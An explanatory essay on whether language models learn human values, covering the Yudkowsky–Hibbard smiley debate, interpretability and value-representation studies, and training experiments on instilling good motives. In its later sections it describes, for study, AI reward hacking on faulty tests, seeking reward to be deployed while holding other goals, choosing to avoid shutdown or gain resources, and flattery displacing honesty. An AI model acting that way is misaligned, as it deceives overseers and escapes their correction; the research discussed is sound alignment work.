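A system might learn about smiles from pictures of dogs, boats and smiling people. The rule "count human smiles" fits these examples, but so does "count anything shaped like a smile". The two rules give different answers only for cases missing from the examples, such as microscopic smileys. In an earlier message, Yudkowsky explained why the designers might never discover the mistake. A young AI can't make microscopic smileys, so nobody has an occasion to correct it. Once it can make them, it can make enough to outweigh any number of human frowns.

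Hibbard had already dropped the idea of a permanently fixed recogniser. In 2004 he proposed that one learning process should keep updating how it recognised human happiness according to whether people agreed with it, while a second learned how to make people happy. Yudkowsky thought this had the same flaw, since the AI could make microscopic speakers that play "Yes! Good job!". Hibbard answered that people rely on shared classifications all the time. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would learn these classifications if it were rewarded for agreeing with people, and almost everybody agrees that a microscopic smiley is not a human being.

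Language models are evidence for Hibbard's view on this point. When one of Yudkowsky's critics asked a model about the microscopic smileys, its answer rejected them, as a person's would. A defender of Yudkowsky objected that a system trained to produce answers people like would give that answer whatever its goal was. But the system must have learned where people draw the line in order to produce such answers. The test is therefore some evidence of what the model represents, but almost none of what it would do with the power to make smileys.

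Hibbard later accepted that a good recogniser was not enough. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) still argues that people cannot adequately describe their values in rules and that machines should learn them statistically. But the book, which lists an affiliation with MIRI, also credits Yudkowsky as a leader in warning about AI goals that omit social norms. It adds a safeguard against an AI corrupting the source of its own rewards. The AI judges outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another, so it has less to gain from changing people to make them easier to please.

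### What Yudkowsky predicted in 2008

The passage that best supports Barnett's reading of the record is in *Magical Categories*, a later essay about Hibbard's plan. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote there that beginners think the difficulty is forcing an AI to obey, but "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". "Friendly AI" was his term for AI that is good for people. He meant that people would have to convey the boundaries of categories such as "good", and that no training data they could give a young AI would fully mark out those boundaries.

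Part of the argument rests on the number of possible definitions of a concept. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A definition of a smile classifies each image as a smile or not, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible definitions. Any realistic set of labelled pictures fits a vast number of them, and which one the system learns depends on the kinds of rule it tends to favour.

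New situations can also raise moral questions that the old examples don't cover. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American patient with severe brain damage whose life support was publicly disputed. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece couldn't teach an AI whether switching off that support was murder, because no ancient Greek was on life support.

*Magical Categories* is hard to reconcile with the view that MIRI only ever worried about whether an AI would care about human values. The AI in the essay acquires a bad goal because its teachers can't convey the right one. But the essay describes what people could teach a young AI, and doesn't suggest that a superintelligence would remain ignorant of human values. In a comment on the subject, Yudkowsky said that a hostile AI would model people's moral reasoning very accurately in order to manipulate them. It would have no reason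 to work out what they would think if they knew all the facts.

Bensinger similarly argued in 2013 that an AI clever enough to be dangerous might well know what its makers had wanted, but that they would have had to give it the right goal before it became that clever. The slogan that the AI "knows but doesn't care" comes from this argument. Barnett observes that the AI in the argument cares a great deal about the goal its programmers wrote and ignores only what they meant by it, so the trouble still starts with a mistake in specifying the goal.

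The record partly supports both sides. Yudkowsky did distinguish an AI's knowledge from its preferences long before language models, as he maintains. But he also thought that labelled examples could not convey human values well enough to use as a goal, and Barnett says GPT-4 has weakened that claim.

The older argument assumed that people would have to choose an AI's goal before the AI understood them well enough to help. But GPT-4 had a broad grasp of human values while its developers could still retrain it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he hadn't expected a system like GPT-4, but said that the route to superintelligence is harder to predict than the abilities a superintelligence will have.

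*Magical Categories* also underestimated what neural networks would learn. Yudkowsky mocked the idea of creating a chess program by showing a network sequences of winning and losing moves. Networks later learned board games by roughly this method. One network in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned from expert games and then from playing against versions of itself. Without looking ahead, it won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time. The number of rules that fit the data is therefore a poor guide to which rule a network will learn. But a game of Go ends with a clear winner, which gave AlphaGo a reliable correction in positions no human had played, and no such result exists for a moral question that nobody has faced.

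One of the essay's warnings would apply even if machines learned concepts perfectly. Yudkowsky supposes that Hibbard's AI learns exactly which human expressions count as smiles. Once it is powerful enough, it takes people's faces, fixes them in permanent smiles and copies them. The designers communicated the concept correctly, but they chose smiles as the goal when they wanted people to be happy.

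Yudkowsky later added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* complaining that critics misrepresent the essay as a prediction that superintelligences would not understand human values. He says it is about the complexity of what an AI would have to want. That is a fair description of the essay, whose example isn't an AI. The note does not explain the remark about communication in the later *Magical Categories*.

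### Simple for the AI, but perhaps not correct

By 2023 machines could judge ordinary outcomes sensibly without anyone writing out human values by hand. Soares did not dispute this. He had also conceded that value might be simple relative to everything an AI has observed. He accepted that language models had removed one possible source of trouble, an AI that develops with very little exposure to people and finds them completely foreign.

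Soares doubted that language models had learned compact and correct concepts of value, and he compared them to monkeys. Monkeys behave in ways that spread their genes. They may even risk their lives for about two of their children or eight of their cousins, because either group carries, on average, as many copies of a given rare gene as the monkey itself. But a monkey has no concept of genetic fitness that anyone could pick out of its brain and turn into its goal. Soares thinks a language model might similarly express many good moral intuitions without having any single concept that would lead to a good future if a superintelligence optimised it.

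His opponent in the debate replied that monkeys can't reason about genes, but advanced language models can discuss what people would want after reflection about as well as people can. The opponent thought a closer comparison was a system that gets laughs by repeating popular jokes. Such a system would fail with a new audience if it had never learned what makes a joke funny, but should do much better if it had. The opponent also admitted that humans don't have a clean concept of an ideal future either, and expected models to learn only people's rougher idea of human values.

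Soares's monkey example shows that good behaviour doesn't prove a system has a good concept, but it doesn't follow that language models lack one, since a model can learn many ideas that a monkey cannot. To find out, researchers would have to examine what models represent and test them on cases their training text doesn't cover.

Even if a model learns a correct and compact concept, training might select a simpler one as its goal. Another participant in the debate over Barnett's argument pointed out that as a model learns more about the world, wrong goals become easier to describe along with the right one. Suppose that at first it takes 1,000 bits of information to specify "what is good for people" and 990 to specify "what people will approve of". After the model has read a great deal, these fall to 20 and 10. If both goals fit the training equally well, and each extra bit halves the chance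 that training will select a goal, then approval is about 1,000 times as likely to be selected as goodness, both before and after the reading. Learning from human text has made the description of the right goal fifty times shorter without making that goal more likely to be selected.

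## How much of what people value language models represent

The optimistic argument starts from the claim that language models represent nearly everything people care about. Researchers can test this claim without knowing a model's goals, but they first have to define "nearly everything".

Suppose people care about 100 attributes. One model represents 99 of them perfectly and has no concept of the last, while another represents all 100 with small errors. Both might score 99 per cent on a test that averages over the attributes, but only the first leaves one out entirely, like the face without a nose in Grace's example. A good test therefore needs a list of attributes and a separate score for each. It also needs a measure of how closely people match one another, because no model can match everyone when people disagree.

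Many studies use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values that people hold across cultures. They include security, achievement, tradition, benevolence and stimulation. Stimulation covers the novelty that Yudkowsky's repetitive mind lacked. Schwartz arranged the ten in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other.

Researchers test models in three main ways. They ask models to recognise or judge values, compare how models and people organise concepts, and look for concepts in a model's internal states.

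### Asking models about values

The simplest test is to show a model a description of someone's behaviour and ask which value it expresses. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) argues that researchers should do this before they ask whether a model endorses a value. It provides 1,000 short Russian texts, each labelled by two people, and asks models to name the main Schwartz value and two alternatives. The alternatives matter because one action can express several values: fitting a lock on an elderly neighbour's door expresses both security and benevolence.

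In another recognition test, reported in *How Well Can a Large Language Model Infer the Value Representations*, one copy of a model wrote a text expressing a chosen value and a second copy had to identify it. Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral models generally did well. They had the most trouble with self-enhancement, Schwartz's group of values concerned with power and personal success. This design is more lenient than one with human labels, because two copies of a model share the same mistakes. If both took benevolence to mean politeness, the second copy's answer would still be marked correct.

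Models do less well at judging cases as people would. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) compared models' judgements about how to allocate resources fairly with those of human participants. The models matched the corresponding participant's answer 55 to 67 per cent of the time. Larger models did no better, and advanced reasoning models such as GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with people less often than the small model Phi-4 did.

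These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree. If three out of four participants accept an allocation, a model that always accepts it will match only 75 per cent of the answers. The models agreed with people most where people agreed with one another. But human disagreement was the same for Phi-4 and the lowest scorer, DeepSeek-R1, so it can't explain the 12-point difference between them. A model might also represent what most people would say and still give a different answer.

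*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) provides better evidence that models represent many separate attributes. The study asked 21 models to rate how strongly 751 English nouns relate to each of 14 dimensions, including emotion, morality, taste and social life, and compared their ratings with people's. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The best model's average correlation with the human ratings was 0.76, whereas two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.89. Larger models did better on this test.

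### Comparing how models and people organise concepts

A model could learn to give sensible ratings while organising its concepts quite differently from people. To study how people organise concepts, psychologists show them three things, such as a lion, a banjo and a car, and ask which is the odd one out. Millions of these choices show which things people consider similar, and statistical methods can then find the dimensions that best explain them.

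In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million such judgements about 1,854 objects from models. The judgements yielded 66 dimensions, most of which people could easily interpret, and the objects clustered much as they do in human judgements. The models were early ones, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, according to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026). Du and colleagues describe the models' representations as similar to human ones in fundamental ways but not identical.

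People don't always agree with each other on this task either. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimated that even a perfect predictor could match only about 68 per cent of people's choices, compared with a third for guessing. The model it tested, LLaMA3-70B, fell short of 68 per cent and differed from people most on visual dimensions.

A larger comparison suggests that more capable models do not always have more human-like concepts. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, collected 35,000 similarity judgements about 128 objects from each of 77 open models. Training to follow instructions was the best predictor of a human-like result. Several open models matched people better than the much more capable GPT-5.4. FastText, an older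 and far simpler method that assigns each word a fixed list of numbers, also did notably well.

When Studdiford and colleagues repeated the study with 213 emotion words, the same features of a model predicted how closely it matched people. But among the words for objects, models matched people better on concrete and typical ones than on those with several meanings. Good results for words like "lion" and "banjo" may therefore not hold for words like "dignity" and "freedom", which are abstract and have several meanings.

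Chlapanis and colleagues found a much larger gap when they let models choose what to say about abstract words. They asked models for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, then sorted the answers into four kinds: sensation and movement, emotion and other inner states, social life, and verbal association. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned inner states less often. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models were not reliably better.

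The 0.97 figure comes from comparing group averages. An individual would match a group's average less closely than another group would, so comparing 0.37 with 0.97 exaggerates how far a model is from a typical person. The result still contrasts sharply with the rating test, which involved many of the same dimensions. The models could rate how strongly a word relates to emotion, but often didn't mention emotion unprompted. They therefore represent the attribute, but a model reviewing a plan might not mention how the plan would feel to the people affected unless asked.

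### Sensory and bodily concepts

A model trained on text has never smelled a rose or felt tired, so concepts tied to the body are a natural place to look for omissions. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. The ratings covered, for example, how exciting a flower is and how much people experience it by smell or through movements of the torso.

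Xu and colleagues compared the models with individual people as well as with averages. On all seven dimensions that did not directly concern the senses or movement, they found no sign that GPT-4 resembled individual people less than people resembled one another. The same was true of only four of the six sensory dimensions and two of the five movement dimensions. Models that had also learned from images did better on visual dimensions, but Studdiford and colleagues found that training on images did not make a model's overall similarity judgments more human. The models Xu and colleagues tested were from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

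The evidence on emotion is mixed. Xu and colleagues' models matched people well on it, but Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, found some of the largest differences there. They asked 20 people and five models to rate 766 words from spoken stories on ten dimensions. They also recorded magnetic signals from the brains of a storyteller and 22 listeners, and tested how well each set of ratings explained the way the listeners' brain activity followed the storyteller's. Both sets helped to explain it, and larger models came closer to the human pattern. Besides emotion, the biggest gaps were in social content and whether something is alive, and all three matter a great deal to what people value.

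A model that matches people poorly on a bodily dimension might still judge the related value correctly. Xu and colleagues note that people with little or no sight from birth can learn about colours from language and represent them much as sighted people do. Similarly, a model might know that people hate nausea, and what causes it, even if its ratings of words for bodily movement differ from people's.

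### Reading concepts from a model's internal states

A model's answers to questions are only indirect evidence of what it represents, so some researchers examine the numbers it computes internally. One tool is a probe, a small program that learns to detect a concept from those numbers.

*BACH-V* (2026) trained a probe for each of a set of human values. Each probe responded more strongly to texts about its value than to texts about the others. This held whether the model was explaining a value in the abstract, interpreting an event or reasoning about a decision, so the probes were not just detecting one style of writing. When the researchers altered the model's internal representations of the values, its interpretations and decisions changed too.

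The arrangement of the values inside a model also partly resembles Schwartz's circle. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) extracted a direction for each of the ten values from a model's internal states and reduced the directions to a two-dimensional map, which kept 72.5 per cent of the variation between them. The map's fit with the circle's four broad regions was about 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect.

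Chlapanis and colleagues used a second tool, the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler features. For most of the dimensions in their rating test, they found a feature in Google's small Gemma 3 models whose activity correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Strengthening the best feature for social content raised the share of social properties the model listed by 14.7 percentage points. They warn that a missing feature doesn't prove the model lacks the information, because the autoencoder captures only part of what the model represents.

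Researchers began using such tools partly because the model's neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this impression was mostly mistaken. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimated that, in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the numbers depend on what counts as one job.

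A month later, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported related findings from a research programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Each fact was usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to it.

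Legible neurons would make it easier to find out which values a model represents, though neither of the two studies described here tried to do this. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that one model predicts text almost as well with only its most active neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a blog post by inneratom-ai (2026), extended the test to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text but a larger number of them, so there are more neurons to interpret. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

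Carlsmith cautions that interpretability researchers find what they look for. Ten probes for Schwartz's ten values can't reveal a value that Schwartz left out, or a concept in the model that no human has. Describing every neuron avoids this problem to some extent, because researchers don't choose the concepts in advance, but the descriptions are still in human terms. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron that adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the inputs that activate this neuron didn't mention John.

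The choice of examples matters too, as testingthewaters (2026) argued in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to the Goodfire work. Interpretability is supposed to warn people about behaviour in situations nobody expected, but a description of a neuron that fits ordinary text may not fit those situations.

### What the tests and the training text leave out

Standard questionnaires cover few values. Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, note that well-known frameworks have between 6 and 19 dimensions. They combined several frameworks into a list of 87 values, which they say is not meant to be exhaustive. More than a year later, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) still reduced models' answers to scores on Schwartz's ten values.

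Questionnaires of this kind are also designed to show how people differ, so researchers have little reason to include questions about things that everybody wants. Yudkowsky's example of a world full of discoveries that nobody is there to experience depends on such a value. Researchers would learn nothing by asking people whether they want their experiences to be conscious.

The results also depend on how researchers ask. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave models questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. They read the answers in three ways: from the probability of each option's label, from the probability of the whole answer, and from the text the model wrote. The results from all three methods changed substantially when they changed the style of the prompt, reversed the order of the labels, or replaced letters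 with numbers, even though none of these changes affects the meaning of a question.

Tests of concept structure can have the same weakness. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) measured similarity by listing features, comparing three things at a time, and rating pairs. All three methods gave much the same structure for people's concepts. The distances between concepts in the model's feature lists accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in those from people's feature lists, but the model's pair ratings accounted for only 32 per cent. That model is old, but the result is a reason to distrust conclusions about a model's concepts based on a single task.

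Some cultures have also left much less text than others. Cahyawijaya and colleagues studied 25 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, all with plenty of training text. They translated every answer into English before comparing them. This stops differences in language from looking like differences in values, but it could remove distinctions that English lacks.

Johnson et al. (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, show how an uneven mixture of training text can affect a model's summaries. They asked a 2021 version of GPT-3, which had received little training beyond predicting text, to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from different cultures. Its summaries presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and Angela Merkel's humanitarian appeal as an argument for controlling immigration. The values in United Nations documents changed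 less. The study is weak evidence about how current models summarise, but in these examples the model changed the values in the text rather than simply leaving them out. It may well have had the concept of public safety and still described gun policy in terms of liberty.

Other values may hardly appear in text because people can't put them into words. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) argues that language alone can't fully convey some sensations from inside the body, even if many people write about them. People may rely on such sensations when they find music moving or a room uncomfortable. The claim rests more on argument than on measurement. A model could still learn which rooms people avoid, but it would have more trouble with a new kind of room that nobody had been in.

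People will also come to hold values that don't exist yet. A current model, like the imagined model trained on the writings of 1700, may have some of the ideas needed to work them out, but researchers can't use a survey to check whether people will come to agree with the result.

### Whether different minds learn the same concepts

These gaps would matter less if models had to learn human concepts to understand the world at all. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, different learners studying the same world converge on the same concepts. For example, a litre of air contains more molecules than anyone could track, but its temperature and pressure are enough to predict most of what it will do. Any mind trying to predict how gases behave would therefore have good reason to develop the concept of temperature.

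John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on this hypothesis, considers it his main disagreement with Yudkowsky. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to be fundamentally alien, at least where it matters. Wentworth writes that if he gave up the hypothesis, his other views about AI would look basically like Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky's answer was more qualified than Wentworth's guess. In 2022 he had written that whatever went on inside GPT-3 was probably "incredibly alien". He now said that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, since the concept helps to predict the natural world. He expected an AI's concepts to differ more from human ones when they were about what one can do with things, and most when they were reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses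 them. His example was "easy to understand", which depends on who is trying to understand, and an AI that works nothing like a person might have no use for the concept. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective.

About a year and a half later, Wentworth agreed that an AI wouldn't apply "easy to understand" to itself as people do. But he thought even a mind very unlike a human's might naturally use the concept to predict people. He also said that the first things he would want from a powerful AI are science and engineering, which require few reflective concepts.

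Another participant gave a stronger reason to expect an AI to represent human values. Knowing the correct answer to a mathematics problem helps in predicting the mistakes students will make on it. Likewise, a system will better predict what people write if it clearly represents the values they are struggling to express. This applies directly to language models, which learn by predicting human writing. It might even lead a model to represent something like the values people would hold on reflection, as long as their words and actions give some sign of how their views would develop.

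The evidence from language models doesn't settle the dispute. These models learned from human text, so their human-like concepts may show only that they copied people, not that every learner would develop the same concepts. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith makes the related point that current AIs need to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness at a very early stage. An AI that learned mainly from its own experiments would not have this advantage.

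Different AIs might also converge on concepts that are not human. One critic of the hypothesis expects very powerful AIs to model the world in similar ways, all of them unlike ours. Chlapanis and colleagues found a mild version of this pattern in language models, whose free associations resembled one another's much more than they resembled people's. The models came from different companies, but their similar training text and methods could explain the resemblance without any deeper convergence.

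An AI whose concepts differ from people's might misrepresent human values in two ways. If it lacked a way of seeing the world that people find natural, its model of their values could omit a whole dimension. If it saw distinctions that people don't, it might divide one human value into several and get the boundaries wrong.

### Why no test can certify that nothing is missing

Suppose a model passed a perfect test on each of the 87 values that Cahyawijaya and colleagues listed. If those values were a random sample of everything people care about, the tester could be fairly confident that less than 3.4 per cent was missing from the model. If 3.4 per cent were missing, the chance of drawing 87 values that were all present would be 0.966⁸⁷, or about 5 per cent.

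Even then, if people cared about 1,000 attributes, around 30 could be missing. Losing just one can be ruinous if nothing else makes up for it.

The 87 values aren't a random sample, either. Researchers took them from earlier studies, so they are all values that people have named. People write most about the values they can name, and a model that learns from writing is most likely to represent those. Success on the list is therefore weak evidence that a model represents attributes nobody has named, and making the list longer doesn't remove the bias.

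Researchers can look beyond their lists to some extent. Du and colleagues derived their 66 dimensions from judgements of similarity instead of choosing them beforehand. Testers could similarly ask people and a model to judge whole situations, then look for disagreements. If people dislike an outcome that the model rates highly, the model may be missing something, even if nobody can say what it is. But testers can only present situations they have thought of, and people can only judge situations they understand. An attribute that is present in every situation anyone has experienced would never cause a disagreement.

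Looking inside the model doesn't remove the difficulty, because even a complete catalogue of its neurons would list only the concepts it has. A reader would have to think of a concept to notice that it wasn't listed, and the model might still represent that concept through a combination of neurons listed under other names. Researchers are also not close to having a complete catalogue. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to understand models fully by breaking them into parts, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team has moved towards work that can help with safety sooner.

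Researchers disagree about how much the lack of a guarantee matters. In a debate over whether machines can learn human concepts, one researcher compared the problem to designing the world's largest bridge. Past bridges may suggest that the design will hold, but no engineer would build it without first running simulations. The researcher concluded that a method that can't be verified is useless for safety. A critic answered that the bridge only has to stand, and that evidence can make this more or less likely without proving it. The tests of 2025 and 2026 provide evidence of this kind. They make it unlikely that a current model lacks any value that people often write about, but they barely test for values that people haven't named.

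## How training turns a known value into a motive

A model can represent the concept of honesty perfectly and still lie whenever a lie is useful. To make the model honest, training has to connect that concept to what the model does. The result is a motive, which is a pattern inside the model that makes it more likely to take some actions and less likely to take others. Examples include a tendency to avoid false statements or to seek a reader's approval.

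Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports a gap between knowing good traits and acting on them. Researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on invented blog posts, emails and research papers about a Gemini with certain good traits. They tested its knowledge of the traits with abstract questions, such as asking it to name three important values. Early models got better at listing the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Adding example conversations in which the assistant behaved well was an effective way to instil the traits.

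### Why rewarded behaviour doesn't settle the motive

Developers can't write a motive directly into a model. When reinforcement learning makes highly rated answers more likely, it strengthens whatever processing helped produce them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) gives the example of an AI that earns reward for picking up rubbish. Training strengthens the circuits that made it reach for rubbish when it saw some.

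Many motives can produce the same rewarded behaviour. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to care about red barns, but it could also paint the barn because it likes bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from the barn's owner. They think the most likely result is a mixture of many preferences.

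*The behavioral selection model* applies the same reasoning to an AI that writes programs. The AI's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. An AI with any of three very different kinds of motive could earn the highest reward. It might want the reward itself, or something closely tied to it. It might want something unrelated, such as a distant future full of paperclips, and seek reward only because developers are more likely to use an AI that scores well. Or it might have a patchwork of narrow drives, such as passing tests when there are tests and getting a high score from the reward model when there is one.

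The motive the developers wanted, to write the program the user needs, may do worse in training than all of these, because a program that passes a faulty test scores higher than a correct program that fails it. Even when every motive leads to the same behaviour in training, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasises that the outcomes after training can be radically different.

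Reward only partly determines which motive a model ends up with. Some motives are easier for a network to form than others, partly because of what it learned in pretraining. Training also never optimises behaviour perfectly. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying certain ways of cheating, so training can't reinforce them, and the models stay closer to what they learned from text.

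A made-up example shows how pretraining and reward combine. Suppose that after pretraining a model is nine times as likely to develop an honest motive as a desire for approval. If both motives earn the same reward, the odds stay at nine to one. But if the scorer sometimes prefers a flattering falsehood, and each such case raises the odds of approval over honesty by 10 per cent, the two motives are about equally likely after 23 cases, since 1.1²³ is about 9. After 50 cases, approval is about 13 times as likely as honesty. A good start from pretraining therefore helps most when the reward doesn't distinguish between the motives, and repeated mistakes in the reward can overcome it.

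### Carlsmith's comparison with evolution

In his 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith argues that pretraining makes human concepts more likely to shape a model's motives, though it doesn't guarantee that they will. For example, when post-training starts to reward honest answers, the model already has a concept of honesty that training can build on.

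He contrasts this with evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares often compare to AI training. Natural selection favours creatures that pass on their genes, yet humans don't generally care about genetic fitness for its own sake. They want things such as sex and tasty food, which used to go along with fitness, but contraception let them have sex without having children. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to go wrong in a similar way, by producing drives that fit the reward only until the AI has new options.

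Carlsmith replies that evolution could not make humans want genetic fitness directly, because nobody had the concept until quite recently. An AI developer has the option of making a model want to be honest.

A language model learns about honesty before post-training begins, whereas people learned about genetic fitness long after evolution had shaped their drives. People still don't pursue fitness even though they now have the concept, so the comparison gives some support to Carlsmith's view that timing matters.

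Carlsmith also points out that fairly basic training has made models act decently in many situations that the training didn't cover. He complains that pessimists treat strange behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour there as evidence that it is easy. When models have misbehaved, they have mostly pursued aims that people can recognise, such as finishing a task, protecting a value they were taught or playing a character. When he wrote the essay, he had not seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue for a goal that seemed truly alien.

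He still thinks it quite plausible that current models' motives would look alien to anyone who really understood them. He argues for relying on such models anyway, but his argument depends on building AIs that follow instructions safely, instead of AIs that people would trust to run the world.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

Yudkowsky and Soares think human data helps only a little. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they suggest that relying on this data is like asking a million monkeys with typewriters for the first act of *Hamlet*, with spelling mistakes corrected, instead of the complete works of Shakespeare. The monkeys' chances would be astronomically better, but they would still fail.

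This is because they think a "complex tangle of machinery" drives an AI's behaviour, and that the AI doesn't learn a list of words and then choose the nicest ones as goals. They cite chatbots that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic. Human concepts might become part of this machinery, but only as parts of drives that are loosely related to what people mean by the words.

Another page of the If Anyone Builds It supplement considers an AI that picks up a little of every preference it reads about. The page presents this as unlikely, because adopting preferences so freely may be a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure. The AI would also have to favour the things people speak fondly of, or it would care about Hell as much as Heaven. And its preferences would affect one another. People who want to preserve nature might still want to get rid of parasites that cause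 agony, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to change it in some ways.

They conclude that caring about people in the right way is a narrow target, and that a model's good behaviour is weak evidence that training has hit it. A model that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time isn't necessarily 95 per cent nice, since it could have many reasons for acting that way.

The monkeys are a useful comparison only if good motives were extremely unlikely to begin with. Multiplying a chance of one in a trillion trillion by a thousand makes no practical difference, but the same improvement raises a chance of one in two thousand to one in two. Carlsmith and his opponents therefore disagree mainly about the starting chance, which the comparison can't settle.

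Reading human text makes honesty easier to aim at, but also near misses such as flattery, loyalty to one's employer and telling people only what they can bear to hear. So Carlsmith's argument gives more reason to expect human-like motives than to expect the particular motives developers want.

Carlsmith also considers near misses, such as an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it slightly. Schmonesty might still agree with honesty in the new situations that matter. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about bizarre hypothetical cases, but you could reasonably trust both in an emergency. Whether a small difference stays harmless depends on the cases the AI meets and on how hard it optimises.

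### Teaching a model how AIs behave

Experiments can test whether statements in a model's training data affect its behavior. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes one in which researchers trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never trained it on examples of doing so.

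Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried something similar with good behaviour. They trained small language models from scratch, with 6.9 billion parameters each (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The training text differed only in its material about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent invented documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

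The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios and asked it to choose between a good action and a bad one. The bad action always offered some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding a shutdown. The researchers had based the invented documents on 2,671 of the scenarios and held back the rest to test whether what the models learned would carry over to scenarios the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

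| What the model read | Scenarios covered by the documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The difference remained after post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Adding the documents about well-behaved AI only in the last tenth of pretraining was enough to get most of the benefit.

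The extra documents changed what the model expected an AI assistant to do. They probably didn't supply a missing concept, since all the models had already read plenty about honesty and power. This fits Carlsmith's view that training can attach an existing concept to behaviour. But a choice between two written options is close to a test of knowledge. A model could pick the good action because AIs behave that way in the stories it has read, and still behave differently when it has work to do and a real opportunity to cheat. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak to be tested realistically in such situations.

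OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the method in this way. The researchers took a model that had finished ordinary pretraining and was the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, trained another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and gave a third copy neither set. All three then went through the same reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

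On the two-choice scenarios, the models ranked in the expected order, although the differences were smaller than before. In more realistic conversations, the model that had read about good AI and the one that had read about bad AI did about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the model that had read about neither. On tasks where the models acted as agents, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three did not differ significantly overall.

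Training on documents about bad AI sometimes led to better behaviour. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment failures more prominent to a model, which then learns good behaviour more easily. Tice and colleagues similarly found that, after post-training, their model trained on text about bad AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. These results count against the simple idea that a model becomes like the AIs described in its training text.

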